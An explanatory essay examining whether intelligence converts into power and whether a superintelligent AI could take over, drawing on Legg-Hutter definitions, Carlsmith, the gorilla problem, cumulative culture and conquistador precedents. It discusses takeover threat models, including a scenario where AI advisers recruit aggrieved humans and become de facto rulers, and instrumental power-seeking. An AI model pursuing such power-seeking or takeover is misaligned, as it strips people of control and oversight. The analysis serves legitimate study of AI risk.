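# Does Intelligence Give Power over the World, and Could a Superintelligent AI Simply Be Switched Off?

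## What does it mean to say that intelligence is power?

Many people who worry about artificial intelligence worry most about superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including social ones. They fear that such a system could take control of events away from people. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) traces this idea to the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism, which *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) takes as its starting point. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design even better machines,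 soon leaving human intelligence far behind.

The best-known modern versions of the argument come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who started the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. Both assume that a system can turn intelligence into power. Power here means the ability to bring about the outcomes one wants, even against opposition. Many people doubt this assumption, objecting that clever people do not run the world or that anyone who finds a machine dangerous can turn it off. How good those objections are depends a lot on what "intelligence" means, and the word has at least three meanings in this debate.

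### Three meanings of intelligence

Psychologists often use "intelligence" to mean whatever intelligence tests measure, which is best called cognitive ability. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes the first modern test, which the French psychologist Alfred Binet built in 1905 from thirty short everyday tasks, such as counting coins and comparing weights. The scores predicted how well children did at school. People who do well on one kind of mental task also tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. An IQ score places a person relative to a population whose average is set at 100, so the scale is awkward for machines, which don't belong to that population and might one day fall far outside its range.

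Legg and Hutter, who are computer scientists, wanted a definition that would fit a person, a dog or a program. They lined up ten psychologists' definitions, found an individual, an environment and some notion of success in all of them, and boiled them down to this: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." (An agent is anything that perceives and acts.) Then they turned the sentence into a formula:

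Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and μ is one of infinitely many possible environments, each of which gives rewards that depend on what the agent does. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale that never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that reproduces the environment, and each extra bit halves that environment's weight. The agent's intelligence, Υ, is the sum of its expected rewards across all environments, each multiplied by that environment's weight. Nobody can compute the sum exactly, because nobody can compute K. The formula doesn't depend on how the agent works inside. For Legg and Hutter, intelligence is the *effect* of capacities like reasoning and planning, whatever those capacities are.

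Yudkowsky uses "intelligence" broadly, to mean everything brains do that lets humans achieve what mice cannot. One of his early essays describes prehistory as the rise of soft animals with no claws, armour or venom, whose descendants left footprints on the Moon. He and Soares use the same definition in *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, an answer on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that it includes an orator's ability to move a crowd and a soldier's aim, not only what separates nerds from jocks.

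Elsewhere on the site, in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe intelligence differently, as the work of predicting what will happen and the work of steering events toward some outcome. They compare it to an engine. A rocket motor and a hamster's muscles have almost nothing in common inside, but both are engines because of what they do. By this standard, the stock market is intelligent about short-term share prices, and the program Stockfish is intelligent about chess.

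These two descriptions mean different things. "What separates humans from mice" refers to a set of abilities that one could list and examine one by one, while "whatever steers events" refers to results, which is roughly Legg and Hutter's meaning again. It's easy to switch between them without noticing, and most of the problems described below start that way.

### The argument in four premises

Written out, the argument that a superintelligent AI could take over goes like this:

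1. An AI system may come to greatly exceed humans in intelligence, in the broad sense.
2. Such a system could convert its intelligence into influence over people and events, even without a body.
3. That influence could grow into control.
4. People could not stop the system in time.

If all four hold, then a superintelligent AI could end up controlling events whether or not people agreed to it.

People who object that clever people don't run the world usually grant premise 1 for the sake of argument and deny premise 2 or, more often, premise 3. Professors, for example, have some influence but are rarely in charge of anything. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a version of this objection in which power comes from authority and trust. People who say "it's only a program" deny premise 2, those who think each further gain in intelligence brings less power than the last deny premise 3, and those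 who say "just turn it off" deny premise 4.

In practice, people conflate these premises. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct what they call the checkpoints argument, on which humanity gets several chances to intervene before disaster. People could decline to build a superintelligence, withhold the resources it needs, stop short of fully automating the economy, keep it away from weapons of mass destruction, or shut it down when it starts to look threatening. Only shutting it down directly concerns premise 4. Declining to build it keeps premise 1 from coming true, and withholding resources and weapons is an attempt to do the same for premises 2 and 3.

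Other writers divide the argument differently. Müller and Cannon use just two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Their first premise combines all four steps in the list above, so a reader who doubts only the step from influence to control has no separate premise to reject. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, assigns a probability to each of six premises and estimates a roughly 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, which he raised to more than 10% a year later. His premises also cover why anyone would build such systems and why their goals might go wrong. The four premises here deliberately leave that out because they concern only what a system could do.

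### How the claim becomes true by definition

If "intelligence" in premise 2 has Legg and Hutter's definition, the premise means that a system that is extremely good at achieving its goals in a wide range of environments would be able to achieve its goals. Power is the capacity to bring about the outcomes one wants, so on this reading "intelligence gives power" is true by definition, and we learn nothing about AI from it. Anyone defending the argument must then support premise 1 by showing that a real system would be intelligent in this very demanding sense.

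Häggström, for example, links intelligence to power by definition. He considers an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and asks whether it needs anything beyond instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at serving whatever goal one has. He answers that it doesn't, because instrumental intelligence is by definition the ability to achieve goals. This is fine as a point about words, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether an actual program running in a data centre could get control of a paperclip factory.

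Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, makes the same criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares in a January 2026 review for Reason, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*. He argues that they use a single word for both prediction and steering, which builds their conclusion into their premise and makes their argument a tautology. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam without being able to clear it.

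Chilson is right about the logic, at least for the definition in terms of steering, but he is much less convincing about the machines. The review in Reason treats language models as prediction without steering, and attributes any goal-setting to the conventional, interpretable software that companies wrap around them. But developers now train the models themselves to carry out long tasks, and the resulting agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. So AI systems do steer to some extent. A definition can't settle how much they steer, or against how much resistance.

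Even on Legg and Hutter's own terms, the claim that intelligence is power is not entirely circular. They imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". A player who says yes gets the money. By the thirteenth note any sensible player is saying yes every time, but on that note the questioner shoots whoever says yes. A player not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might survive. So intelligence, for Legg and Hutter, means choosing what is *most likely* to succeed given what one knows, and a player can do that perfectly and still lose.

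The formula allows a bigger gap, because an agent could have a very high total and still do badly in the real world. Υ adds up an agent's performance over every environment that a computer could simulate. The real world, with its banks, armies and governments, is only one of those environments, and it presumably has a tiny weight because it is so complicated.

If "intelligence" in premise 2 instead means cognitive ability, the claim is no longer empty, but it is not obviously true either. Legg and Hutter point out that a program might consist only of special routines for completing number sequences, matching shapes and solving verbal analogies. It could earn a respectable IQ and be nearly useless at anything else. Researchers can measure whether people with high scores gain power, and the link could turn out to be weak.

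Müller and Cannon raise a related objection, that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They say that to escape human control, an AI would need general intelligence, a greater degree of what humans have, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and revise them. But the claim that any intelligence can go with any goal, they argue, holds only for instrumental intelligence. Häggström replies that a paperclip-maximiser considering whether to change its goal would have to judge the change by the standard it already has, which is paperclips, so in most situations it would keep its goal. That seems a good answer about goals, unless there are objective moral facts that would sway a clever enough machine, a possibility Häggström takes seriously.

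But Müller and Cannon have another example that is harder to dismiss. AlphaGo and AlphaZero, two game-playing programs, are already superhuman at pursuing a goal, yet they are no threat to anyone because they have no information about anything beyond the board. So premise 1 has to include the breadth of a system's abilities, and someone has to show that a system has that breadth.

What the argument needs, then, is a meaning of "intelligence" that one can check without first looking to see who came out on top. Carlsmith offers one in a footnote. By "more intelligent than humans" he means better at things like planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering, and he says explicitly that he does *not* mean better at achieving objectives. A commenter on *Against intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests something narrower: the ability to search a large pool of strategies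 and select a highly ranked one. Either would do. With Carlsmith's list as the base, and inventing and social skill added, the claim becomes:

An AI system far better than the best humans at planning, learning, inventing, communicating, understanding people and persuading them could gain far more power than a capable human if both started with no money, office or followers. It could do so even if people tried to prevent it.

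Every part of that claim could be false, so it is worth testing. The condition about starting with nothing matters because an heir of middling talent can also be very powerful, thanks to the inheritance rather than the talent. Carlsmith's own argument comes close to being circular at one point, since he defines "advanced capability" as outperforming the best humans at tasks that grant significant power in today's world. He avoids the problem by naming the tasks: scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. We can then check whether being brilliant at each one brings power, and how much.

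People can separate ability from power in this way without being alarmed. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do so in a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), and they expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations. The economist Robin Hanson thinks the focus on intelligence is misplaced altogether. In a comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, Hanson (2012) argues that the concern is successors who could have more capacity than we do and different values, and that it makes little difference whether their capacity comes from intelligence or from raw physical power. This is a fair account of what there is to fear, but a program on a server has no raw physical power, so we still need an argument that intelligence would give an AI that capacity. The usual argument appeals to human dominance over other animals. Carlsmith finds it suggestive but far from airtight,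 since chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice and have never controlled what happens to them.

### "Charisma isn't made in the kidneys"

Yudkowsky and Soares count charisma as part of intelligence, because it comes from the brain just as engineering talent does, and both are among the abilities that humans have and mice lack. This is their reply to people who call intelligence overrated, who tend to be thinking of politicians, chief executives and pop stars. They agree that nerds, on the whole, do not run the world.

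This reply works against the crude form of the objection. "Intelligence doesn't matter, charm does" uses "intelligence" to mean book smarts, which the argument was never about. Anyone who still objects has to make the much bolder claim that even a system with both superhuman charm and superhuman engineering skill would fail to get its way.

The reply has limits, though. The brain also produces things that nobody would call intelligence, such as stage fright. A more serious problem is that the reply is about how *humans* come by their charm. Human mental abilities go together to some degree, which is the pattern behind the *g*-factor, but the same may not be true of machines. Legg and Hutter observe that if somebody changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while IBM's computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. A system trained on coding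 and mathematics could become astonishingly good at both and stay clumsy with people. Today's language models also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it by people trying to charm or persuade one another, so some social skill wouldn't be surprising. But we need experiments on persuasion to find out how much they have, because we can't infer it from the fact that human charisma comes from the brain.

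Swoboda and colleagues avoid the problem differently, by adopting Bostrom's definition, on which a superintelligence greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest. They note that these domains include persuasion and manipulation, so a superintelligence has social skill by definition. That's true, and it saves premise 2, but it makes premise 1 a stronger claim. Suppose a company builds a system that is superhuman at mathematics and mediocre at negotiation. It isn't a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. It might still be able to do a great deal, or it might not, and the kidney reply doesn't help us decide which.

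### Could it, and would it?

The discussion so far covers whether an AI *could* get power, which is a separate question from whether it would *want* power. People on both sides regularly answer one question when asked the other.

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish predicting the world from steering it. They write that two minds that are very good at predicting will tend to agree in their predictions, but two minds that are very good at steering may steer toward quite different outcomes, like equally skilled generals on opposite sides of a war. Bostrom calls the general principle the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. This is a claim about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that arguments of this kind aim to show only that logic and physics rule out almost no pairing of intelligence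 and motive. They don't show how likely any particular pairing is, including a hostile one.

The reason to expect AI systems to seek power comes from instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help with many other goals. Staying in operation is the standard example, and acquiring resources is another. Carlsmith treats the claim that capable, strategic agents would have such incentives by default as a separate hypothesis.

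An AI's ability to gain power is separate from its motivation to seek it. An AI could have strong incentives to seek power but be very bad at getting it, or it could be fully able to take power but have no interest in doing so until a person told it to for their own purposes.

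## Do evolution and history show that intelligence gives power?

The usual evidence that an AI could get its way comes from gorillas, which are among our closest relatives. They are much stronger than people, but people decide whether any gorillas will be alive in a century. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. In a passage from his 2019 book that *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes, he points out that around ten million years ago the ancestors of gorillas accidentally started the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have essentially no future "beyond that which we deign to allow".

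Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that intelligence gives humans power over the world and over other species. He concludes that because humans are going to build systems with superhuman intelligence, they will have to keep power, forever, over things far more powerful than themselves.

The comparison doesn't show which mental abilities gave humans their power. In Aventine's interview *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, Russell says that chimpanzees have much better short-term memories than people, even for strings of digits, but that this doesn't help them control us. So one species can be better than another at some mental skill and still depend on the other's choices for its survival.

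Carlsmith also starts from what humans have done to the planet, with Tokyo and the Large Hadron Collider among his examples, and he thinks something about our minds must be central to it. But he attributes the chimpanzee argument to other people, and his doubts go beyond the point about mice. He notes that human control over other species has limits; rats, for example, are hard to get rid of. He also thinks it debatable whether "intelligence" best explains the control humans do have, even if one adds culture and technology. He points out that a single human with no education and no help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

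Carlsmith's main reservation is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people choose how to build and train AI systems. This difference is a reason to hope that people can shape an AI's goals or limit what it can do, but it isn't evidence about how much power a very intelligent system would have if they failed.

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) also questions the evolutionary evidence, arguing that it doesn't show that general intelligence is obviously valuable to a species. The paper concedes that only an intelligent species could deliberately prevent a mass extinction, for instance by deflecting an asteroid, but weighs this against the new dangers that intelligence creates, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. This may well be right about survival, but survival is different from power, and a species needs considerable power to design a virus that could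 wipe it out.

### The explorers who starved

Carlsmith's remark about the lone human leads to the main rival explanation, cumulative culture. On this account, people got their power by learning from one another and keeping what they learned. Each generation inherits techniques, improves a few and passes them all on, until everyone depends on knowledge that nobody could have worked out alone, and even clever people are rather helpless without it.

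*The Secret of Our Success*, a lecture by the Harvard evolutionary biologist Joseph Henrich (2016), illustrates this with the Burke and Wills expedition of 1860, whose members became trapped along Cooper's Creek in the Australian interior. Aboriginal people had lived as hunter-gatherers in Australia for some 60,000 years, but the explorers couldn't fish or hunt well enough to feed themselves. They lived on fish that local people gave them and on bread they made from nardoo, an aquatic fern, after watching the locals make it.

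Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, which the body needs to use the nutrients in food. The local Yandruwandha people roasted the spores, ground the flour with water and exposed the cakes to ash, and each step made the plant less toxic, according to the BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* Burke, Wills and their companion King ate plenty of nardoo but were still starving. Only King survived, because he turned to the Yandruwandha for help and they kept him alive for months until other Europeans arrived. Henrich writes that "no general intelligence bailed them out", though any local adolescent could have done everything the three men needed to do.

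The anthropologist Robert Boyd describes a similar case in *Culture*. All 129 men on Sir John Franklin's 1845 Arctic expedition died, mostly of starvation and scurvy, in a region where the Inuit had been raising children for at least 700 years. Boyd estimates that an instruction manual for Inuit technology alone would run to thousands of pages, and Franklin's men had two winters to work out what it would contain.

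These stories show that intelligence isn't enough, but they don't show that culture rather than intelligence explains why some groups can do so much more than others. Testing that would require groups with similar brains but different access to other people's knowledge. Henrich thinks Tasmania comes close. Rising seas cut the island off from the mainland, and its population was around 4,000 by the time Europeans arrived. Over thousands of years the Tasmanians lost, or never developed, bone tools, fishing, nets, cold-weather clothing and boomerangs, and ended up with about 24 tools. The people just across the strait in Victoria, who stayed in contact with the rest of Australia, had nearly all of the Tasmanian tools plus hundreds more. Isolation had left the Tasmanians with fewer people to learn from, and Henrich considers innate differences an unlikely explanation for the gap.

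Tasmania is only one case, and Tasmanians may have given up some of these things because they no longer needed them, though that seems less likely for warm clothing. Henrich has two other pieces of evidence. Among ten societies in Oceania, those with larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones. And in a laboratory experiment he ran with Michael Muthukrishna, 100 people tried to reproduce a target image in complicated editing software, then passed their results and up to two pages of notes to the next "generation". Some participants could learn from five predecessors and others from only one. By the tenth generation, everyone in the five-predecessor group was more skilled than everyone in the one-predecessor group.

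Reasoning still matters, though. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) ran a computer-based experiment in which people and simple learning programs produced virtual artefacts. Human reasoning played an important part in the innovations, but groups made more complex things than any isolated individual could make in the same time. Copying can't accumulate anything unless somebody occasionally has a good idea, or at least recognises a lucky accident. According to the cultural explanation, though, the ideas can be small. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* argues that fairly weak individual intelligence, applied by a whole population over many generations, can produce things far beyond the ability of any single genius. The paper clip and the dinner fork, for example, each came after a series of worse versions.

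### Toddlers against apes

If culture is what sets humans apart, young children should be unusually good at learning from other people, but not much better than apes at everything else. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this by giving the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The researchers chose that age because the children could talk but were years away from reading, arithmetic and school. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have beaten the apes by a similar margin on every kind of task.

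The physical tasks involved keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities and understanding tools. The social tasks involved following someone's gaze, understanding a gesture, working out what a person was trying to do, and solving a puzzle after watching a demonstration.

| Average share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
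| Using a stick to get a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a puzzle after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The chimpanzees did as well as the children on the physical tasks, and were three times as likely to fetch a reward with a stick. The children scored about twice as high on the social tasks and were far better at learning from a demonstration. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) notes that later tests of bonobos gave similar results.

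The social-learning score rests on just three puzzles. Humans designed and ran the tests, which may have favoured the human children, although Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no significant difference between apes partnered with a human and apes partnered with another ape. The children also did better than the chimpanzees on three of the four tasks about physical causes. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that humans might specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions.

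The chimpanzees were also older, ten years on average, while the children were two and a half and had most of their growing up still to do. Adult humans clearly reason about the physical world better than adult chimpanzees, and a tie at that age doesn't contradict this. Henrich attributes much of the later improvement to culture, because people inherit number systems and ideas like the wheel and the lever rather than having to invent them. But children's brains also mature over those years, and a test of toddlers can't show how much each contributes.

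The dispute over the gorilla argument is partly about words. When Henrich says that intelligence isn't the secret of our success, he means an individual's problem-solving ability. Learning from a demonstration counts as intelligence in the broad sense, so Yudkowsky and Soares could agree with him and keep their argument. But Tasmania is a problem for them on any definition. If Henrich is right about it, people with equally good brains differed greatly in their ability to shape their surroundings because some had more people to learn from. Gorillas lack both the human brain and the stock of knowledge it inherits, so comparing them with humans can't show how much of human power comes from each.

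### What culture means for a machine

If human power comes mostly from accumulated knowledge, one brilliant machine is less alarming than the gorilla comparison suggests. A superintelligence that had to discover everything for itself would be more intelligent than Wills, but it would lack accumulated knowledge, as he did at Cooper's Creek.

But AI systems don't start there. Developers train them on much of what humans have written, so they begin with a large part of the knowledge that people took thousands of years to build up. Russell expects every general-purpose AI to have access to "all the knowledge and skills of the human race, and more besides". Carlsmith also points out, in a footnote, that artificial systems are much easier to duplicate and edit than brains, and that information moves more easily between them. A human expert needs years to train an apprentice, while a program's owner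 can copy its files in an afternoon. Keeping a backup also protects against the Tasmanian problem of skills dying out with the people who had them. So software may have the features that, on the cultural account, made humans powerful to a greater degree than we do, even before one counts how many copies could run at once.

Russell's "all the knowledge and skills" is too generous, though, because writing leaves a lot out, including tacit skill, which people pick up by practising alongside someone who already has it. The Inuit seamstress in Boyd's essay who invents a waterproof stitch can show her relatives how to make it, but a written description might not help them much. Even seeing people make nardoo bread didn't save Wills and his companions.

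Often the people with the skill don't know why it works either. Henrich stresses that useful practices can spread without anyone understanding them, and that people tend to come up with reasons afterwards, sometimes wrong ones. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people make it edible by leaching and toasting it at length. Small amounts of leftover cyanide can't be tasted but can do serious harm in the long run. An intelligent cook who skipped the tedious part to save time would see nothing wrong with the result. Someone writing down the recipe might leave that part out too, and a machine that learned from the text would repeat the mistake.

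On the other hand, chemists eventually explained nardoo and manioc, and now anyone can read the explanation. Such gaps in written knowledge close as people write more down, and perhaps faster if they film themselves at work. The need for experiments is a more lasting limit. Written records contain only the results of trials people have already run, so a system would need new trials to do something new in the physical world, such as making an unfamiliar material or predicting how a particular city will react to a shortage. These trials take time and equipment however clever the experimenter is, though intelligence would still help by letting the system skip many of the bad ones. In mathematics and programming, this limit nearly disappears because a computer can check the work.

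Having many copies may also help less than one would expect. Derex and Boyd found that groups produced the most complex artefacts when information was easy to get and the population was large but only partly connected. Presumably partly separate groups try different things before they share what they've learned. A million copies of one model that shared everything immediately would be fully connected, and they might all tend to make the same guess. But this is an extrapolation from an experiment about human prehistory, and a system that knew of the problem could keep some copies apart.

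So the cultural explanation weakens Russell's version of the argument, that intelligence alone gives humans their power. It does less to show that an actual AI system would be weak, because nobody is proposing to build one without training it on human writing.

### Cortés and Pizarro

Comparing humans with gorillas is also little help in understanding what happens when the weaker side has armies and governments, so people turn to history. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that small groups with only modest advantages have sometimes taken over very large societies. He was arguing against the idea that an AI would need to be stronger than everyone else combined to take over.

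Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, over 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlán. Cortés talked his way into the city, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him for a time. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. The people of Tenochtitlán then rose up and drove him out with heavy losses. He took refuge with the Tlaxcalans, who were already considering rebellion against the Aztecs, and in 1521 he came back and captured the city.

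Francisco Pizarro had only 168 soldiers when he entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532. He approached the emperor Atahualpa with promises of peace, ambushed his retinue, captured him, and gave orders through him for months before killing him. Some of the Inca generals then helped Pizarro take the capital, Cuzco. A later puppet ruler, Manco Inca, rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but couldn't retake the city. Although Pizarro captured the emperor quickly, Spain didn't fully control the region until 1572.

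Kokotajlo thinks better weapons were only part of the explanation. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. He suggests that the Spanish were also cunning strategists and diplomats, good at judging whom to befriend and which promises they could get away with breaking.

Matthew Barnett, commenting on the AI Impacts post, objects that it leaves out the main cause, disease. Drawing on books by Charles Mann, Alfred Crosby and Jared Diamond, he argues that smallpox and other infections from Europe and Asia had wrecked these societies, and that the invaders' strategy had relatively little to do with it. Smallpox reached Peru before Pizarro. Around 1526 it killed the emperor Huayna Capac, most of his court and then his heir. Two surviving sons fought the civil war, which one of them, Atahualpa,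 had only just won when Pizarro arrived. Barnett adds that Europeans couldn't conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, when they had quinine against malaria, although many African societies were no better armed than the Aztecs or Incas.

Kokotajlo replies that if disease cut the strength of the American empires by 90%, the Spanish defeated opponents 1,000 times their size rather than 10,000 times, which is still astonishing. Barnett thinks this treats an epidemic as though it only made a country smaller. When nine people in ten die, nobody knows who is in command, and the society may be unable to organise any defence. Barnett also cites estimates that smallpox killed 60% to 90% of the Inca population within a few years, while Kokotajlo puts the loss by the time of the conquest nearer to half.

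The order of events in Mexico helps a little in separating the effects of cunning and disease. Smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had found allies in Tlaxcala and taken the emperor hostage, so disease can't explain his early success, which seems to have come from cunning. But he had also lost the Aztec capital by then, and he took it for good only after the epidemic, so he may have needed smallpox to win. In Peru the epidemic came before the conquest, so we can't separate the effects of cunning and disease there.

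Kokotajlo's third case, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, involved neither plague nor civil war. Afonso seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and sometimes against opponents who had more cannons. This is good evidence that the larger force doesn't always win. But Afonso had better ships and more support from home, and, as Barnett points out, he mostly took trading ports, which is a much smaller achievement than governing an empire.

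Kokotajlo, who says he isn't a historian, at first accepted a caveat that such conquests might need "times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew it after reading three history books, and said in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that his overall opinion hadn't changed. The evidence about cunning still warrants caution, because much of it comes from the conquerors. Gardiner observes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war and the native population as childlike. Such writers are likely to exaggerate how easily the Spanish outwitted their opponents.

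A bigger difficulty is that the conquerors in these cases weren't more intelligent than the people they conquered. Kokotajlo attributes their cunning to experience. The Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports along the African coast, and Pizarro presumably learned from Cortés. This is another example of cumulative culture. The cases apply to AI only if greater intelligence could substitute for experience, and Kokotajlo says only that "perhaps" it could. That's plausible for a system that has read every surviving account of a coup or a conquest, but the conquistadors' success isn't evidence for it.

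These conquests are much better evidence that allies give power. In the final assault on Tenochtitlán, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so about 99% of his soldiers were local. He depended on people who already hated Aztec rule. Pizarro needed first an emperor whom others obeyed, then generals willing to change sides. Both men also started with steel, horses and guns, and Kokotajlo concedes that their claim to speak for a powerful kingdom may have been crucial in getting them an audience at all.

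An AI system without a body would depend on people at least as heavily. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a conflict in which humans with AI advisers defeat humans without them, and the advisers gradually become the real rulers. For that to happen, the AI would have to find people with a grievance or an ambition and be useful enough that they kept taking its advice. They wouldn't need to want an AI in charge. The Tlaxcalans joined Cortés to be rid of the Aztecs, but after the victory the Spanish broke their treaties with their native allies and took control of the whole region.

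## Among people, how much does cognitive ability count beside charisma and social skill?

If an AI without a body would need allies as much as Cortés did, it matters whether intelligence helps anyone win followers. Researchers have matched the test scores of more than a million people to what those people went on to do. This is much better evidence than the few presidents and billionaires that people tend to cite when they argue that intelligence doesn't help.

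Most of these researchers report a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. If test scores and income had a correlation of 1, you could calculate a person's income exactly from their score, and at 0 the score wouldn't help you guess. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in income that goes along with variation in scores. A correlation of 0.3 is respectable by the standards of psychology, but it leaves 91% of the variation unaccounted for.

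### Winning followers

*Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) pooled 151 samples from earlier studies and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership. The correlation rose to 0.27 after correcting for the narrow spread of intelligence in many of the samples. People's impressions of a leader's intelligence correlated more strongly with leadership than test scores did. Perhaps seeming intelligent matters more than being intelligent, or perhaps people who admire a leader assume that the leader is intelligent.

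Personality predicts effective leadership about as well as intelligence does. DeRue, Nahrgang and colleagues (2011) cite an earlier review that found correlations of 0.16 to 0.24 between personality traits and effective leadership. They also point out that these reviews didn't test intelligence and personality together, so nobody knew whether the two had separate effects. The University of Florida's press release about Judge's study, *In Picking Leaders, Intelligence Secondary To Personality, UF Study Shows* (2004), ranks personality higher in its headline, although the two are nearly tied on these numbers. In the release, Judge attributes the charisma of Bill Clinton and Ronald Reagan partly to their being extroverts.

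The sociologist Tarmo Strenze has collected results like these for many kinds of success. The table shows some of the correlations with intelligence from *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2015), including a breakdown of the leadership results.

| Outcome | Correlation with intelligence | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Level of education reached | 0.56 | 59 |
| Status of occupation | 0.43 | 45 |
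| Productivity of the group one leads | 0.33 | 14 |
| Becoming the leader of a group | 0.25 | 65 |
| Income | 0.20 | 31 |
| Other people's ratings of one's leadership | 0.17 | 64 |
| Popularity within a group | 0.10 | 38 |
| Success in negotiation | 0.07 | 5 |

Intelligence tests are good at predicting how far people will get in education, which is close to what Binet designed them for. They are poor at predicting who will be liked or who will strike a good bargain, although the evidence on bargaining comes from only 862 people. People with high scores are slightly harder to persuade (a correlation of −0.12), but there's little evidence that they are better at influencing others.

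The bottom rows of the table are fair evidence that cognitive ability gives little power over other people. If intelligence is defined broadly enough to include negotiating skill, those rows show only how much of it the tests miss.

### Can a leader be too clever?

In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed a reason why very clever people might make poor leaders. Suppose people will follow someone cleverer than they are, but only while they can understand what that person is talking about. Simonton put the limit at about one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores are spread, which is 15 or 16 points on an IQ scale. Suppose also that everyone cleverer than the leader is a potential critic. The leader's influence is then the share of the group who are less clever but can still keep up, minus the share who are cleverer:

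[F(x) − F(x − 1)] − [1 − F(x)]

Here x is the leader's ability in standard deviations above the group's average, and F(x) is the share of the group who score lower than that. The formula gives −16% for a leader of average ability, because half the group are potential critics. The best result is +19%, for a leader about 1.2 standard deviations above average. At three standard deviations the result falls to +2%, because hardly anyone can follow the leader's argument, even though hardly anyone is able to criticise it. The ideal leader is therefore about 18 IQ points cleverer than the average member, and a cleverer group will want a cleverer leader.

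In *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) studied mid-level managers, mostly from multinational companies. The managers took a twelve-minute intelligence test, and their subordinates, colleagues and bosses rated how they led. The researchers estimated that the average subordinate had an IQ of about 106, so they expected ratings to peak at a manager's IQ of 124. Ratings peaked at about 120 and fell above that.

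This is the best evidence that clever people fail because they are clever, but it isn't strong. Only 171 of the 379 managers took the intelligence test. Their average IQ was about 111, and if the scores were normally distributed, only about ten managers would have scored 128 or more. The downward part of the curve depends on those few people. They may also have been unrepresentative, because a manager with an IQ of 135 and a gift for dealing with people might well have been promoted out of middle management already, leaving behind those without the gift. Antonakis and colleagues adjusted for personality, which helps with this problem, but only as far as a questionnaire can measure personality.

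Antonakis and colleagues also warn that they measured how people saw their managers, and that a manager with poor ratings may still get good results. They give US presidents as an example. Simonton found a correlation of 0.55 between presidents' estimated intelligence and historians' ratings of their performance, far higher than any of the leadership figures in the table. Yet the brightest presidents tended to enter office with the narrowest victories. Antonakis and colleagues quote a cynical remark by another psychologist, Gibb, that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". Both the intelligence estimates and the performance ratings were made in retrospect, so the correlation may be partly due to admiration for a president raising both.

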